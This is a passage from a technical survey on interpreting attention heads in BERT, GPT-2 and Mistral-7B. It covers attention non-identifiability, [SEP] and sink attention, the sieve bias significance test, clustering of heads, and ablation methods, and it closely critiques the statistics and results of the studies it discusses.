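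The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, from a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its output. They concluded that anyone who wants one true, faithful explanation from attention should be concerned by their adversarial models. Neither paper tested a transformer. In BERT-base, a weight belongs to one of 144 heads and usually has several more layers between it and the output, so there is even less reason to assume it explains a prediction.

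Clark and colleagues replied to Jain and Wallace that they wanted to know what information a model learns, so a head that follows a grammatical relation would interest them even if the model did not always use it for a particular task. This is a reasonable answer, but it limits what their results can show, because a head's accuracy at finding direct objects is then no better evidence that the model uses this information than a probe's accuracy is.

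### Different weights with the same output

Jain and Wallace found alternative attention weights by experiment. Brunner and colleagues proved that, for a long enough input, a transformer head generally has infinitely many sets of attention weights that give exactly the same output.

If three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3 in an attention head, weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2. Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 also give 0.4 + 0.4 + 1.2 = 2. The middle token has the largest weight in the first case and the smallest in the second, but the head's output is the same, so the difference cannot affect later parts of the model.

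For a real head, let a be the row of n attention weights from one token, and let T be the matrix whose rows are the n vectors that the tokens contribute. The head's output is aT. Another row of weights, a + ã, has the same output and still sums to 1 if

ãT = 0 and ã_1 + ã_2 + … + ã_n = 0

Every contributed vector passes through a value vector of length d_v, so T has at most d_v independent columns. The two conditions therefore give at most d_v + 1 independent equations for the n unknown weights, so the weights can change freely in at least n − d_v − 1 directions. In BERT, d_v is 64, so an input of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 such directions.

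The new weights also cannot be negative. Softmax weights are always greater than zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions is allowed. The weights have little room to change only when the head gives almost all its weight to one token.

A single sentence usually has far fewer than 65 tokens, which is too short for this proof to apply, so the result does not undermine most tests that compare attention heads with grammar. It matters more for the 128-token segments in which Clark and colleagues measured attention to [SEP].

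*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objected that the proof ignores how a head computes its weights. With the keys fixed, a head can change its weights only by varying a query of 64 numbers, so it cannot produce every possible row of 128 weights. It may therefore be unable to produce many of the alternatives, and how many depends heavily on the length of the keys. Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly objected that Jain and Wallace's weights did not come from any trained model.

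Brunner and colleagues also proposed a correction, effective attention, which removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. In the example with three tokens, both sets of weights have the same effective attention of 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. These numbers also give an output of 2, but they sum to 0.86, and in other cases some can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that keeps the weights positive and summing to 1.

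### Attention to [SEP] as a no-op

Clark and colleagues suspected that BERT's heads attend heavily to [SEP] as a no-op when their usual function does not apply. For example, in head 8-10, the direct-object head, non-nouns mostly attend to [SEP].

Clark and colleagues tested the no-op hypothesis by computing the gradient of BERT's word-prediction loss with respect to each attention weight. A gradient near zero means that slightly changing the weight would hardly affect the loss. The gradients for attention to [SEP] became very small starting in layer 5, where attention to [SEP] also becomes high. This supports the hypothesis, although a gradient measures only the effect of small changes and does not show what would happen if a head could not attend to [SEP] at all.

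The test also does not explain how a head can give a token most of its weight and take almost nothing from it. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) explains this using the vectors that the weights multiply. A head transforms token j's hidden state x_j into a vector f(x_j), then multiplies it by a_ij, the attention weight from token i to token j. The size of the contribution is the length of the product, ‖a_ij f(x_j)‖, so a token with a large weight can still contribute little if its vector is short.

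Here is an example with invented numbers for the word "bark":

| Token | Attention weight | Length of f(x) | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |
| dogs | 0.10 | 12 | 1.20 |
| bark | 0.05 | 5 | 0.25 |
| [SEP] | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |

[SEP] has eight times the attention weight of "dogs" but contributes only two thirds as much. An attention map shows only the weights, so "dogs" would seem to hardly matter.

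Differences of this size occur in BERT. In one head of layer 2, Kobayashi and colleagues measured vector lengths from 0.96 to 12.66, so a weight of 0.07 on the longest vector contributes slightly more than a weight of 0.90 on the shortest. Lengths typically vary much less, with a standard deviation of about 22% of the average. Weights are therefore a better guide for ordinary words than the extremes suggest.

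Special tokens are the main exception. Kobayashi and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the weight a token receives and the length of its vector, over all heads:

| Token | Correlation |
|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

When [SEP] gets a large attention weight, its vector tends to be short, which largely offsets the weight. Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied the weights by the vector lengths and found that special tokens and punctuation generally contributed little, despite their large weights.

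Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector, but only 0.06 with its average attention weight. BERT therefore seems to reduce the influence of words such as "the" mainly through shorter vectors, which attention maps do not show.

Effective attention supports the same conclusion, because the middle-layer peak at [SEP] disappears after Brunner and colleagues' correction. But the three results are not fully independent, and all three methods may mostly be detecting the short [SEP] vectors. The gradient for a weight is the dot product of f(x_j) with the gradient at the head's output, so a short vector tends to produce a small gradient. A short vector also leaves more of the weight in the part that effective attention removes.

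Kobayashi and colleagues ran a more independent check of their measure, which multiplies attention weights by vector lengths. They used attention in a German–English translation model to match each word with its translation, then compared the matches with human annotations. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with the weights alone and 25.0% with their measure. The average error rate across all layers fell from 68.5% to 60.4%.

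Their measure still ignores direction, so two long vectors that point in opposite directions and cancel each other both count as large contributions. The measure also covers only the attention step, so it leaves out the residual connection and everything that later layers do with the result.

### Attention sinks

Decoder-only models have no [SEP] between segments, but many of their heads give most of their weight to the first token. Vig and Belinkov explain this in GPT-2 as tokens attending there when nothing else is relevant, which is close to the no-op hypothesis. Sok and colleagues measured the same behaviour, known as attention sinks, in the much newer Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3.

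In one respect, the case for a no-op is stronger here than in BERT. The first token can attend only to itself, so if every input begins with the same marker, that marker's hidden states are the same whatever text follows, and a head that attends to it receives a fixed vector. BERT's [SEP] can attend to the whole input, so Clark and colleagues had to check that it mostly doesn't.

Zeroing a head that attends mostly to the sink could damage the model even though the head passes on almost nothing about the text. The head's output may be a long, fixed vector that later layers depend on. Sok and colleagues' sink score is an average of attention weights, so it does not measure the vector's length.

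The softmax may be part of the cause, because it forces the weights to sum to 1 even when no token is relevant. A variant called softmax-1 adds 1 to the sum of the exponentials before dividing. If four tokens have a score of −3, the softmax gives each of them 0.25, while softmax-1 gives each about 0.04 and leaves most of the weight unassigned.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* compared softmax with softmax-1 in its simplified model. With softmax, heads that had not found the relevant token had to attend to irrelevant ones, which made the attention maps noisy. Softmax-1 reduced this attention, and the heads became more specialised. The experiment used artificial data, so it supports the explanation for attention sinks but does not show how much of the effect in a large language model comes from the softmax.

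## Statistical tests for the role of a head

A researcher who calls an attention head positional or syntactic needs a rule for deciding which heads qualify. By 2020 almost every study had its own rule, so it was hard to compare labels or tell how reliable they were. Pande and colleagues proposed replacing these rules with the same score and significance test for every role.

### Problems with the earlier labels

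Rules and thresholds differed between papers, and even within one. Voita and colleagues used their 90% rule only for positional heads. They counted a head as syntactic only if it beat a fixed-position baseline by at least 10% at finding grammatical partners. Clark and colleagues used a similar baseline without an exact margin, and Kovaleva and colleagues used an image classifier to categorize heads.

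Such rules are easy to confuse. The 90% rule concerns how often a head's largest attention weight falls on the same neighbour, but Pande and colleagues describe it in their introduction as requiring 90% of the head's attention to stay near the current token.

Clark and colleagues treated attention to [CLS] and [SEP] as a finding, while Htut and colleagues left it out of their analysis. This choice affects more than half of all attention in BERT's middle layers.

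Most methods gave a head or a map only one label. A head that attends to the previous token may also link many objects to their verbs, but Kovaleva and colleagues' classifier would label its maps only as diagonal. Most methods also relied on averages over many inputs. A head can have a high average because it attends to [SEP] very strongly in a few inputs, even if it attends to [SEP] no more than to other tokens in the rest.

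Finally, most of the evidence came from BERT-base, GPT-2 small and a few translation encoders. Pande and colleagues addressed the other problems, but they studied only BERT-base.

### The sieve bias score

For each role, Pande and colleagues define a sieve, the set of tokens that a head with that role should attend to from the current token.

| Role | Tokens in the sieve |
|---|---|
| Local | The current token and its neighbours up to two positions away, usually five tokens |
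| Syntactic | Tokens that an automatic parser links to the current token |
| Block | Tokens in the same sentence |
| Delimiter | [CLS] and [SEP] |

The sieve bias score is the average attention weight inside the sieve divided by the average weight over the whole input. Because the weights from one token sum to 1, it simplifies to

score = w × n / s

where w is the share of attention that goes to the sieve, n is the number of tokens in the input and s is the number in the sieve. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1 for every role.

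Suppose a head processes an input of 20 tokens, where even attention would give each token 0.05. If the head gives five local tokens a total of 0.60, they average 0.12 each, and the local score is 0.12/0.05, or 2.4. If it gives two delimiters a total of 0.36, they average 0.18 each, and the delimiter score is 3.6. The head has a higher score for delimiters even though it gives more total attention to the local tokens.

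Pande and colleagues calculated the score for 1,000 inputs and tested whether its true mean was above 3. They used a one-tailed z-test:

z = (sample mean − 3) / (standard deviation / √1,000)

A head gets the role if z is above about 1.645, which corresponds to p < 0.05. Each role has its own test, so a head can have several roles or none.

They chose the threshold of 3 by rounding up the average of all the scores, about 2.8. They acknowledged that this choice was still subjective, but the threshold was the same for every role.

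### Results for four fine-tuned models

Pande and colleagues pre-trained their own BERT-base and fine-tuned it separately for four tasks: QNLI, QQP, MRPC and SST-2 (sentiment classification of single sentences). On average, 73.43% of the 144 heads (about 106) were delimiter heads and only 9.37% (about 13) had no role.

The share of heads without a role looks very different from the results of Kovaleva and colleagues, who found no distinct structure in between 32% and 61% of attention maps. But their classifier labelled individual maps and had no syntactic class. A head whose map looks irregular can still give [SEP] enough attention to count as a delimiter head under the newer method.

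On average, 70.9% of syntactic heads were also local, with a range of 42.1% to 88.8% across tasks. The rank correlation between local and syntactic scores was 0.78 for QNLI, 0.81 for QQP, 0.85 for MRPC and 0.73 for SST-2. Block heads overlapped only slightly with either group.

Pande and colleagues also split the four roles into nine narrower ones, such as attending to [SEP] or linking a verb and its subject. One head in the QNLI model had eight of the nine roles, while another in the same layer had only the [SEP] role. Heads with many roles were most common in layers 5 to 9 for three tasks, but in earlier layers for QQP. In the last three layers, delimiter heads were often the only ones with any role. They add in a blog summary that heads attending to [CLS] tend to be in early layers and heads attending to [SEP] in later ones, which agrees with the earlier studies.

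Fine-tuning mainly changed the last four layers. The average delimiter score fell there, mostly because heads attended less to [SEP], and the average block score rose. Pande and colleagues took this as support for the idea that attention to [SEP] is a no-op, which is less necessary once fine-tuning has given a head a function. That is plausible, but this comparison uses averages without a significance test and doesn't measure what the heads contribute to the output.

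### What the significance test adds

Pande and colleagues argued that averages are unreliable because some heads have skewed scores. They showed one head that failed their z-test even though its average score was at least 3. But the z-test also tests the average, so outliers can still determine the result.

Suppose a head shows no preference for delimiters in 900 inputs and scores 1 on each. In another 100 inputs, each with 50 tokens and two delimiters, it gives the delimiters all its attention and scores 25. Its average score is 3.4, which is 0.4 above the threshold of 3. The standard deviation is 7.2, so z is 0.4/0.228, or about 1.76. The head therefore passes as a delimiter head, although it shows no preference for delimiters in 90% of the inputs. Testing the share of inputs that score above 3 would have been a better safeguard.

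With 1,000 inputs, the test is only slightly stricter than requiring an average above 3. For a head whose scores have a standard deviation of 4, the average has to exceed 3.21. Pande and colleagues report that only 1.8% of all p-values were between 0.05 and 0.95. A head with an average above 3 has a p-value below 0.5, so the test and the simple rule can disagree in at most 1.8% of cases, or about 40 out of roughly 2,300. (The paper does not include this calculation.) The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes the method as using thresholds on the sieve bias score, which is close to how it works in practice.

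Testing 144 heads for four roles takes 576 tests per task. If every true mean were exactly 3, about 29 of these tests would pass by chance. Pande and colleagues do not mention a correction for multiple testing. The strict Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, would require z to be above about 3.75. In the example with a standard deviation of 4, the average would then have to exceed 3.47 instead of 3.21.

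A correction would probably remove few labels, because most p-values were close to 0 or 1. Variation between models is a greater concern. The test accounts for variation between inputs, but all four fine-tuned models came from one pre-trained BERT, so a very small p-value is not evidence that the same share of heads would have a role after another training run.

### How input length affects the score

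The highest possible score is n/s, which a head reaches by giving all its attention to the sieve. The same threshold can therefore be easy, hard or impossible to pass. This table gives the share of attention that a head needs for a score of 3, calculated from the formula:

| Tokens in the input | Needed on five local tokens | Needed on two delimiters |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Impossible | 50% |
| 20 | 75% | 30% |
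| 50 | 30% | 12% |
| 128 | 12% | 5% |

In a 128-token input, a head can qualify as a delimiter head while giving 95% of its attention to other tokens, which makes the figure of 73.43% less striking. Comparisons between tasks are also harder, because a head that always gives delimiters the same share of its attention scores higher on longer inputs.

The formula divides by the average attention over all tokens, including those in the sieve. Pande and colleagues interpret a score of 3 as three times as much attention on tokens inside the sieve as on tokens outside it, but the ratio is higher. In the 20-token input, five local tokens with a total of 0.75 get 0.15 each, while the other 15 get about 0.017 each, a ratio of 9. For two delimiters with a total of 0.30, the ratio is about 3.9.

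The block role has a more serious problem. If an input has one sentence of 10 tokens and another of 30, and a head attends only within each sentence, every token in the short sentence scores 40/10 = 4 and every token in the long one scores 40/30 ≈ 1.33. The average over all 40 tokens is (10 × 4 + 30 × 40/30)/40 = 2.

The result is 2 for any two lengths. If the sentences have n₁ and n₂ tokens, the average is

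(n₁ × n/n₁ + n₂ × n/n₂) / n = 2n/n = 2

Leaving special tokens out of both sentences raises the limit only a little, to about 2.2 for a 40-token input with three special tokens. No head should be able to average 3 except on very short inputs. Yet Pande and colleagues report block heads on all three tasks with two sentences. They mention neither the limit nor its conflict with the results in their paper.

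The scores may have been averaged differently. Giving each sentence equal weight, however short, would allow averages above 3 when the lengths are very unequal. That might explain the block heads for QNLI, which pairs a question with a sentence from a passage. It does not explain the MRPC model well, because block heads appeared in every layer even though MRPC pairs possible paraphrases, which are usually similar in length.

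They may also have counted padding, the empty tokens that bring all inputs in a batch to the same length. If a program pads a 40-token input to 128 tokens and uses 128 as n, a head that spreads its attention evenly over the real tokens scores 3.2 instead of 1. The threshold would then be far too lenient for every role. The paper does not specify how it averages over tokens or whether n includes padding, but the published code should show both. Until someone checks the code, the block results are unreliable, and the share of heads without a role may be too low.

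### Syntactic heads that may only be local

Pande and colleagues say that local and syntactic heads overlap because grammatical partners are often neighbours. This is probably right, but it also means that their test can label a head as syntactic even if it does not respond to grammar.

Suppose every input has 20 tokens and each token has one grammatical partner, which is the previous token a quarter of the time. A head that always gives all its attention to the previous token has a syntactic score of 20 in those cases and 0 in the others, so its average is 5, well above the threshold.

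The results for the narrower roles fit this concern. Heads for subjects overlapped with heads that attend to the next tokens, and heads for objects overlapped with heads that attend to previous tokens. English word order would produce the same overlap, since subjects usually come before the verb and objects after it. For syntactic roles, a fixed-position baseline is a better test than the sieve bias score, which compares a head only with uniform attention.

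In *On the Importance of Local Information in Transformer Based Models*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2020) used an earlier version of the score that avoided this problem by excluding the five local tokens from the syntactic sieve. They measured BERT on the same four tasks and the encoders of two translation models, English–German and English–Russian. In four of these six cases, more than a quarter of the heads had a local score above 3. Far fewer had a syntactic score above 3. Many of the heads labelled syntactic in the later paper therefore probably got that label because they attend to neighbouring tokens.

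Pande and colleagues (2020) also tested whether a transformer needs heads that attend to distant tokens. They trained translation models whose encoder heads could attend only to nearby tokens, and the BLEU score fell by 0.14 for English–Russian and rose by 0.11 for English–German. BERT models with similar restrictions lost about 2–3% on the language tasks. Information can still travel further by passing through several layers, so a model can use a long grammatical link even if no single head spans it.

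*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) gives another reason for caution about calling heads syntactic. It used a probe with the form of an attention head to measure how much information about syntax trees is available to BERT's heads. For English, this probe recovered 28 bits, compared with 23 for the best structural baseline. But none of BERT's actual heads had weights that closely resembled a syntax tree. The tree could still be spread across several heads, with each one following only some of the links.

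### A census of Mistral-7B

In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured all 1,024 attention heads of Mistral-7B, a decoder-only model much larger than BERT, on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. Oskin divided each head's attention among a list of operations according to which tokens received it, rather than testing whether the head had a role.

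The census excludes attention sinks from these shares. It counts as sinks the marker at the start of the text, the first 64 positions, newlines and any token that takes more than 5% of all attention in the passage. Together they received about 60% of the attention. The table shows where the rest went:

| Operation | Which token receives the attention | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Self | The current token | 7.2% |
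| Previous token | The token just before it | 8.1% |
| Near tokens | 2–8 positions back | 18.1% |
| Local band | 9–16 positions back | 6.4% |
| Wider local band | 17–64 positions back | 12.7% |
| Far content | Content words at least 65 positions back | 18.4% |
| Induction | The token after the last occurrence of the current token | 1.7% |
| Induction by internal state | The same, but matching a vector from a middle layer | 1.7% |
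| Copy | An earlier occurrence of the current token | 1.5% |
| Copy, one position earlier | The token before that occurrence | 1.0% |
| Sentence or paragraph start | The token that opens it | 2.5% |
| Numbers and formatting | Number and format tokens | 3.2% |
| Quotes and brackets | The matching quotation mark or bracket | 0.1% |
| No operation | Function words and punctuation at least 65 positions back | 17.3% |

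(The paper counts twelve operations but lists thirteen, not including attention that fits none of them.) Researchers still had to choose this list in advance, whereas clustering methods group heads without one.

The median head gave only 23% of its non-sink attention to its largest operation. For a head with the average amount of attention on sinks, that is about 9% of its total attention. Oskin classed 1,005 heads as diffuse and only one as nearly pure. These results support Pande and colleagues' decision to allow several roles per head, and suggest that a single label is inadequate for a typical Mistral head.

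A head appears more mixed when the list divides its attention into finer categories. Oskin also merged the operations into four families, so that attention to the current token, the previous token and the local bands counted together. By that measure, 191 heads were almost purely local, and another 674 combined local attention with attention to distant tokens. Pande and colleagues' local role is also broad, which is one reason their heads can look more specialised.

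The two methods can also rank a head's roles differently. Far content was the largest operation for 490 heads, more than twice as many as the previous token was, but it covers hundreds of tokens. Suppose a head can attend to 1,000 tokens that are not sinks, and 500 of them are distant content words. With the pooled shares from the table, the sieve bias score would be 0.184 × 1,000/500, or about 0.4, for far content and 0.081 × 1,000/1, or 81, for the previous token. The head attends to distant content less than it would if it spread its attention evenly, although far content is its largest operation.

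How a study treats attention sinks affects its results just as much. In BERT, Pande and colleagues counted attention to special tokens as a role and found it in nearly three quarters of the heads. Oskin removed the comparable sink attention before ranking the operations, reasoning that a head attends to a sink when it has nothing to contribute. One experiment supports treating sink attention separately, since in the two layers tested, spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens did more harm than zeroing the whole head.

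The mix of operations hardly changed with depth. Attention within 64 tokens made up 48–57% of the non-sink total in every group of layers, and far content made up 18–19%. Earlier studies of BERT, by contrast, found clear differences between layers. However, Oskin studied only prose and notes that the shares of sinks and far content depend on passage length.

For induction, Oskin used lift, which divides the attention on a token by the head's average attention at that distance, so a head does not score highly just for preferring nearby positions. The syntactic sieve lacks this kind of correction. Across all heads, the average lift was 1.71 when one token matched an earlier passage, 3.80 when two in a row matched and 4.6 for three or more. For single matches, 107 heads had a lift of at least 3, and in 101 of these it rose by a factor of at least 1.5 for longer matches.

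Oskin also tested whether a head's attention helps to predict Mistral's output. The test used sixteen heads that often attend to earlier occurrences of the current token. It applied a simple rule: the next token will be the one that followed the occurrence they attend to. Oskin chose the heads using half of the novels and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. Thirteen heads were chosen both times.

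Adding this rule to a simple word-based predictor raised its agreement with Mistral's top prediction by 1.56 and 1.60 percentage points in the two tests. Always using the latest occurrence added only 0.59 and 0.74 points, so the heads' choice of occurrence carried useful information. Similar rules based on attention to the current token, the previous token or the tokens 9–16 positions back added at most 0.08 points.

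These heads did more than find the longest repeated phrase. In one example, they completed "to pay the" with "coach" by attending to "to tell the coach" in the preceding scene. In about 10% of the cases where a rule that looked for the longest match made a prediction, the heads were right and the rule was wrong. In roughly four fifths of those cases, the words just before the two occurrences did not match at all. Oskin did not disable the heads in this experiment, so it does not show whether Mistral relies on them to make these predictions.

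## Clustering attention maps without hand labels

Kovaleva and colleagues had to label about 400 attention maps by hand before a program could classify the rest, and the sieve bias score works only for roles that a researcher has already defined. Clustering needs neither hand labels nor predefined roles. A program groups attention heads by similarity, and the researcher then works out what the heads in each group have in common. The researcher still has to choose how to measure similarity, and this choice largely determines which groups can appear.

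### Distances between heads

Clark and colleagues compared all the heads of BERT-base in this way in 2019. For each token in their data, they took the row of attention weights from that token in two heads and calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the rows. If the rows are P and Q, and M is their average, the divergence is

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ_j P_j ln(P_j / M_j) + ½ Σ_j Q_j ln(Q_j / M_j)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two attention rows is 0 if they are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, if no token receives attention in both. For example, if "bark" gives all its attention to "dogs" in one head, and half to "dogs" and half to [SEP] in another, the average row has 0.75 on "dogs" and 0.25 on [SEP], and the divergence is about 0.22.

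The distance between two heads is the sum of these divergences over all tokens. Clark and colleagues used multidimensional scaling to plot the 144 heads in two dimensions while preserving these distances as closely as possible. The plot had several clear clusters, which often corresponded to behaviours they had already found by other means.

Heads in the same layer were often close together. This surprised Clark and colleagues, because pushing heads to behave differently had improved translation in earlier work. They suggested that the redundancy might come from attention dropout, which sets some attention weights to zero during training.

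This distance ignores how far apart two tokens are. A head that always attends one token back and a head that always attends two tokens back both produce diagonals on an attention map, but their divergence is 0.69 for nearly every token, the same as between a previous-token head and a [SEP] head.

### Twenty-one numbers for each head

A year later, Guan and colleagues wrote that they knew of no research with "a clear and reliable method to classify the attention heads without extra human intervention". This is true only in the narrow sense that Clark and colleagues identified clusters by looking at a plot, without using an algorithm to assign each head to one. They had already measured the distances between heads without any labels. Guan and colleagues cite that paper for its comparison of heads with grammar and for the patterns in its attention maps, but do not mention its clusters. They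 also contrast their method with heuristics based on single inputs, although Clark and colleagues had already averaged attention over 1,000 segments.

Guan and colleagues reduced each attention head to 21 numbers. Four of them are the shares of attention that go to [CLS], [SEP], commas and full stops. One is the share that tokens give to themselves. The other 16 divide the remaining attention by distance. If the input has L tokens, each window covers L/16 distances, and the number for window i is

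F(i) = (1/L) Σ_s Σ_t Attention(s, s ± t)

where s runs over all tokens and t runs over the distances from iL/16 to (i + 1)L/16. (Read literally, the printed limits count each boundary distance in two windows. The paper also states that the features of a token sum to 1, so the actual calculation presumably counted each distance once.)

The toy attention map for "[CLS] dogs bark [SEP]" can illustrate this with two windows instead of 16. Each window then covers two distances, and the near one contains only distance 1 once self-attention has its own feature:

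| Feature | Weights from the map | Sum | Divided by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To [CLS] | 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.07 + 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| To [SEP] | 0.25 + 0.07 + 0.20 + 0.64 | 1.16 | 0.29 |
| Self | 0.20 + 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Near window | 0.25 + 0.53 + 0.53 + 0.03 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| Far window | 0.25 + 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The near window sums the weight from "dogs" forward to "bark" and the weight from "bark" back to "dogs", so a head that always attends to the previous token gets almost the same features as one that always attends to the next token. The features also don't record which ordinary words receive the attention, so a head that links objects to their verbs could have the same 21 numbers as one that attends more to rare words.

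The windows are wide, and they get wider as the input gets longer. In a 128-token input, each covers eight distances, so attention to the token ten places back falls in the second window. In a 320-token input, each covers 20 distances, so the same attention falls in the first window. A "diagonal" head in this scheme may therefore have a broad local band rather than a sharp line.

### Four clusters in BERT-large

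Guan and colleagues averaged these features over 1,000 random inputs from SQuAD, a dataset of questions paired with passages, using a BERT-large model already fine-tuned on SQuAD. They plotted all 384 heads with t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two while trying to keep neighbours together, and saw four clusters. They then ran k-means with four clusters. This algorithm starts with four centres, assigns each head to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its heads, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

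| Cluster | Features | Main location | Printed share | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | High in the distant windows, low for special tokens | First layers | 26.04% | 100 |
| Diagonal | High in the near windows, medium for special tokens | Nearly all layers | 25.56% | 102 |
| Dense-vertical | High in the distant windows and for special tokens | Middle layers | 34.11% | 131 |
| Vertical | Very high for special tokens | Higher layers | 13.28% | 51 |

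The printed shares add up to only 98.99%. The diagonal cluster's share, printed as 25.56%, is probably a typing error, because 25.56% of 384 is not a whole number of heads. The other three shares correspond exactly to 100, 131 and 51 heads, which leaves 102, or 26.56%, for the diagonal cluster.

Guan and colleagues report that the clusters match the patterns Kovaleva and colleagues labelled by hand. The match is partial, because both lists have a vertical and a diagonal class but no cluster corresponds to the hand-labelled block class.

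The agreement is also not independent evidence. Guan and colleagues measured attention to special tokens because earlier studies had found vertical stripes there, and measured distance to separate diagonals from dense maps. Clusters built only from these features can hardly reflect anything else. The result does show that these familiar patterns are enough to sort all the heads of BERT-large into groups, which hand labelling a few hundred maps had not done.

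The k-means algorithm probably emphasised the most obvious differences too, because it uses squared distances. If two heads differ only in that one moves a share x of its attention from one feature to another, the squared distance between them is 2x². Moving 0.40 from special tokens to the nearest window gives 0.32, while moving 0.05 between two distant windows gives only 0.005. Small differences between heads that attend to distant tokens would therefore hardly affect the clusters.

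### Stability and the number of clusters

To test whether the clusters depended on the particular data, Guan and colleagues fitted the clustering on a random half of the data, used it to classify everything, and repeated this ten times. They report the share of cases that always received the same cluster:

| Model | Stability |
|---|---|
| Pre-trained only | 95.98% |
| Fine-tuned on SQuAD | 96.26% |
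| Fine-tuned on MRPC | 95.98% |
| Fine-tuned on MNLI | 94.37% |

If the cases are heads, about 14 to 22 of the 384 heads moved to a different cluster. The four models had similar proportions of each type. Many heads stayed in the same cluster after fine-tuning, but some in the highest layers moved. The pre-trained and SQuAD models had more dense-vertical heads in the top layer than the MRPC and MNLI models. Guan and colleagues attributed this to the tasks, since word prediction and answer finding use the final hidden states of all tokens, whereas the MRPC and MNLI classifiers use only that of [CLS].

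High stability does not show that the heads fall into separate groups. If k-means splits adults into two clusters by height, it will cut near the average every time, so most people will always land in the same cluster, even though heights have no gap in the middle. Guan and colleagues took their stability measure from *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010), an overview of how researchers use stability to choose the number of clusters. *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* (von Luxburg, 2009) explains why this method often finds the true number, but it assumes well-separated clusters and suitably chosen starting centres.

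The clusters were stable with three, four or five groups, so stability could not have determined the choice of four. Guan and colleagues chose four because of the t-SNE plot and because people could not tell the patterns apart with three or five. A Gaussian mixture model, another clustering algorithm, gave similar results with the same features. The algorithm assigned heads to clusters automatically, but the choice of features and number of clusters depended on human judgement.

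*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) involved a similar choice. It clustered heads in ESM-C, a language model for amino-acid sequences, after a manual inspection of their attention maps. One standard criterion favoured three clusters and another favoured two. The researchers used three because this separated heads that attend to fixed relative positions from heads that prefer certain amino acids. The clusters contained 62 positional, 28 amino-acid and 12 induction heads, and each matched a pattern from the manual inspection. Here too, the match partly reflects how the researchers chose the number of clusters.

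### Disabling a whole cluster

Guan and colleagues then disabled all the heads in a cluster together, which reduces the risk that similar heads compensate for one another. They either set the attention weights to zero or made them uniform, without retraining the model. The intact model had an accuracy of 82.85 on SQuAD.

| Cluster disabled | Heads | Accuracy with zero weights | Accuracy with uniform weights |
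|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100 | 79.92 | 74.68 |
| Diagonal | 102 | 4.59 | 1.27 |
| Dense-vertical | 131 | 73.33 | 9.13 |
| Vertical | 51 | 81.42 | 53.17 |

The diagonal heads are clearly the most important for this task by either method. Cluster size does not explain this, because the dense cluster is almost as large and zeroing it lowered the score by only 2.9 points. Zeroing the vertical heads lowered the score half as much as zeroing the dense heads, but there are only half as many vertical heads, so the loss per head was about the same.

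The losses are also not additive. Zeroing the vertical heads alone lowered performance by 1.4 points and zeroing the dense-vertical heads alone lowered it by 9.5, but zeroing both lowered it by 26.0. The vertical heads evidently contribute more when the dense-vertical heads are missing. Guan and colleagues call the vertical type insignificant, which fits the 1.4-point loss better than the 26.0-point loss.

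The experiment had no control that zeroed 102 random heads from the same layers, which would show how much of the collapse came from losing local attention rather than from losing that many heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a similar control for Llama-3.1-8B. Zeroing the five most important heads for GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, lowered performance on it by 40.6%, compared with 6.0% for five random heads.

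### Why zero and uniform weights disagree

Judged by zeroing, the vertical heads hardly matter. Judged by uniform weights, they are worth almost 30 points.

In an invented example, the tokens [CLS], "dogs", "bark" and [SEP] contribute values of 1, 12, 6 and 1, so uniform weights give an output of 20/4, or 5.

| Head | Weights | Normal output | Change if zeroed | Change if uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
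| Vertical | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.97 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 3.84 |
| Dense | 0.20, 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 | 5.80 | 5.80 | 0.80 |

The vertical head passes on very little, so removing it makes little difference. With uniform weights, it adds a lot of content from "dogs" and "bark" that later layers don't normally receive from it. Kobayashi and colleagues found that [SEP] has short vectors in BERT-base when it gets large weights, and the same is probably true of BERT-large. If so, the model can do without what the vertical heads normally contribute, as long as nothing else replaces it. Removing a head and making its weights uniform therefore measure different things, and neither measures the head's importance in general.

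*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls the two kinds of damage from ablation deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put the model in a state that never occurred in training. Uniform weights cause a lot of spoofing in a vertical head. They also don't delete all the information the head carried, because the average still depends on the input.

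Zeroing can also cause spoofing, since a zero output may be unusual for a head. To reduce this, Li and Janson replace a component's output with the constant that increases the loss least. They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median attention head or feed-forward block, the best constant caused only 11.1% as much loss as zeroing, so most of the damage from zeroing in that test was spoofing. The collapse to 4.59 may also exaggerate how much information the diagonal heads carry, because zeroing 102 heads across nearly every layer gives later layers very unusual input.

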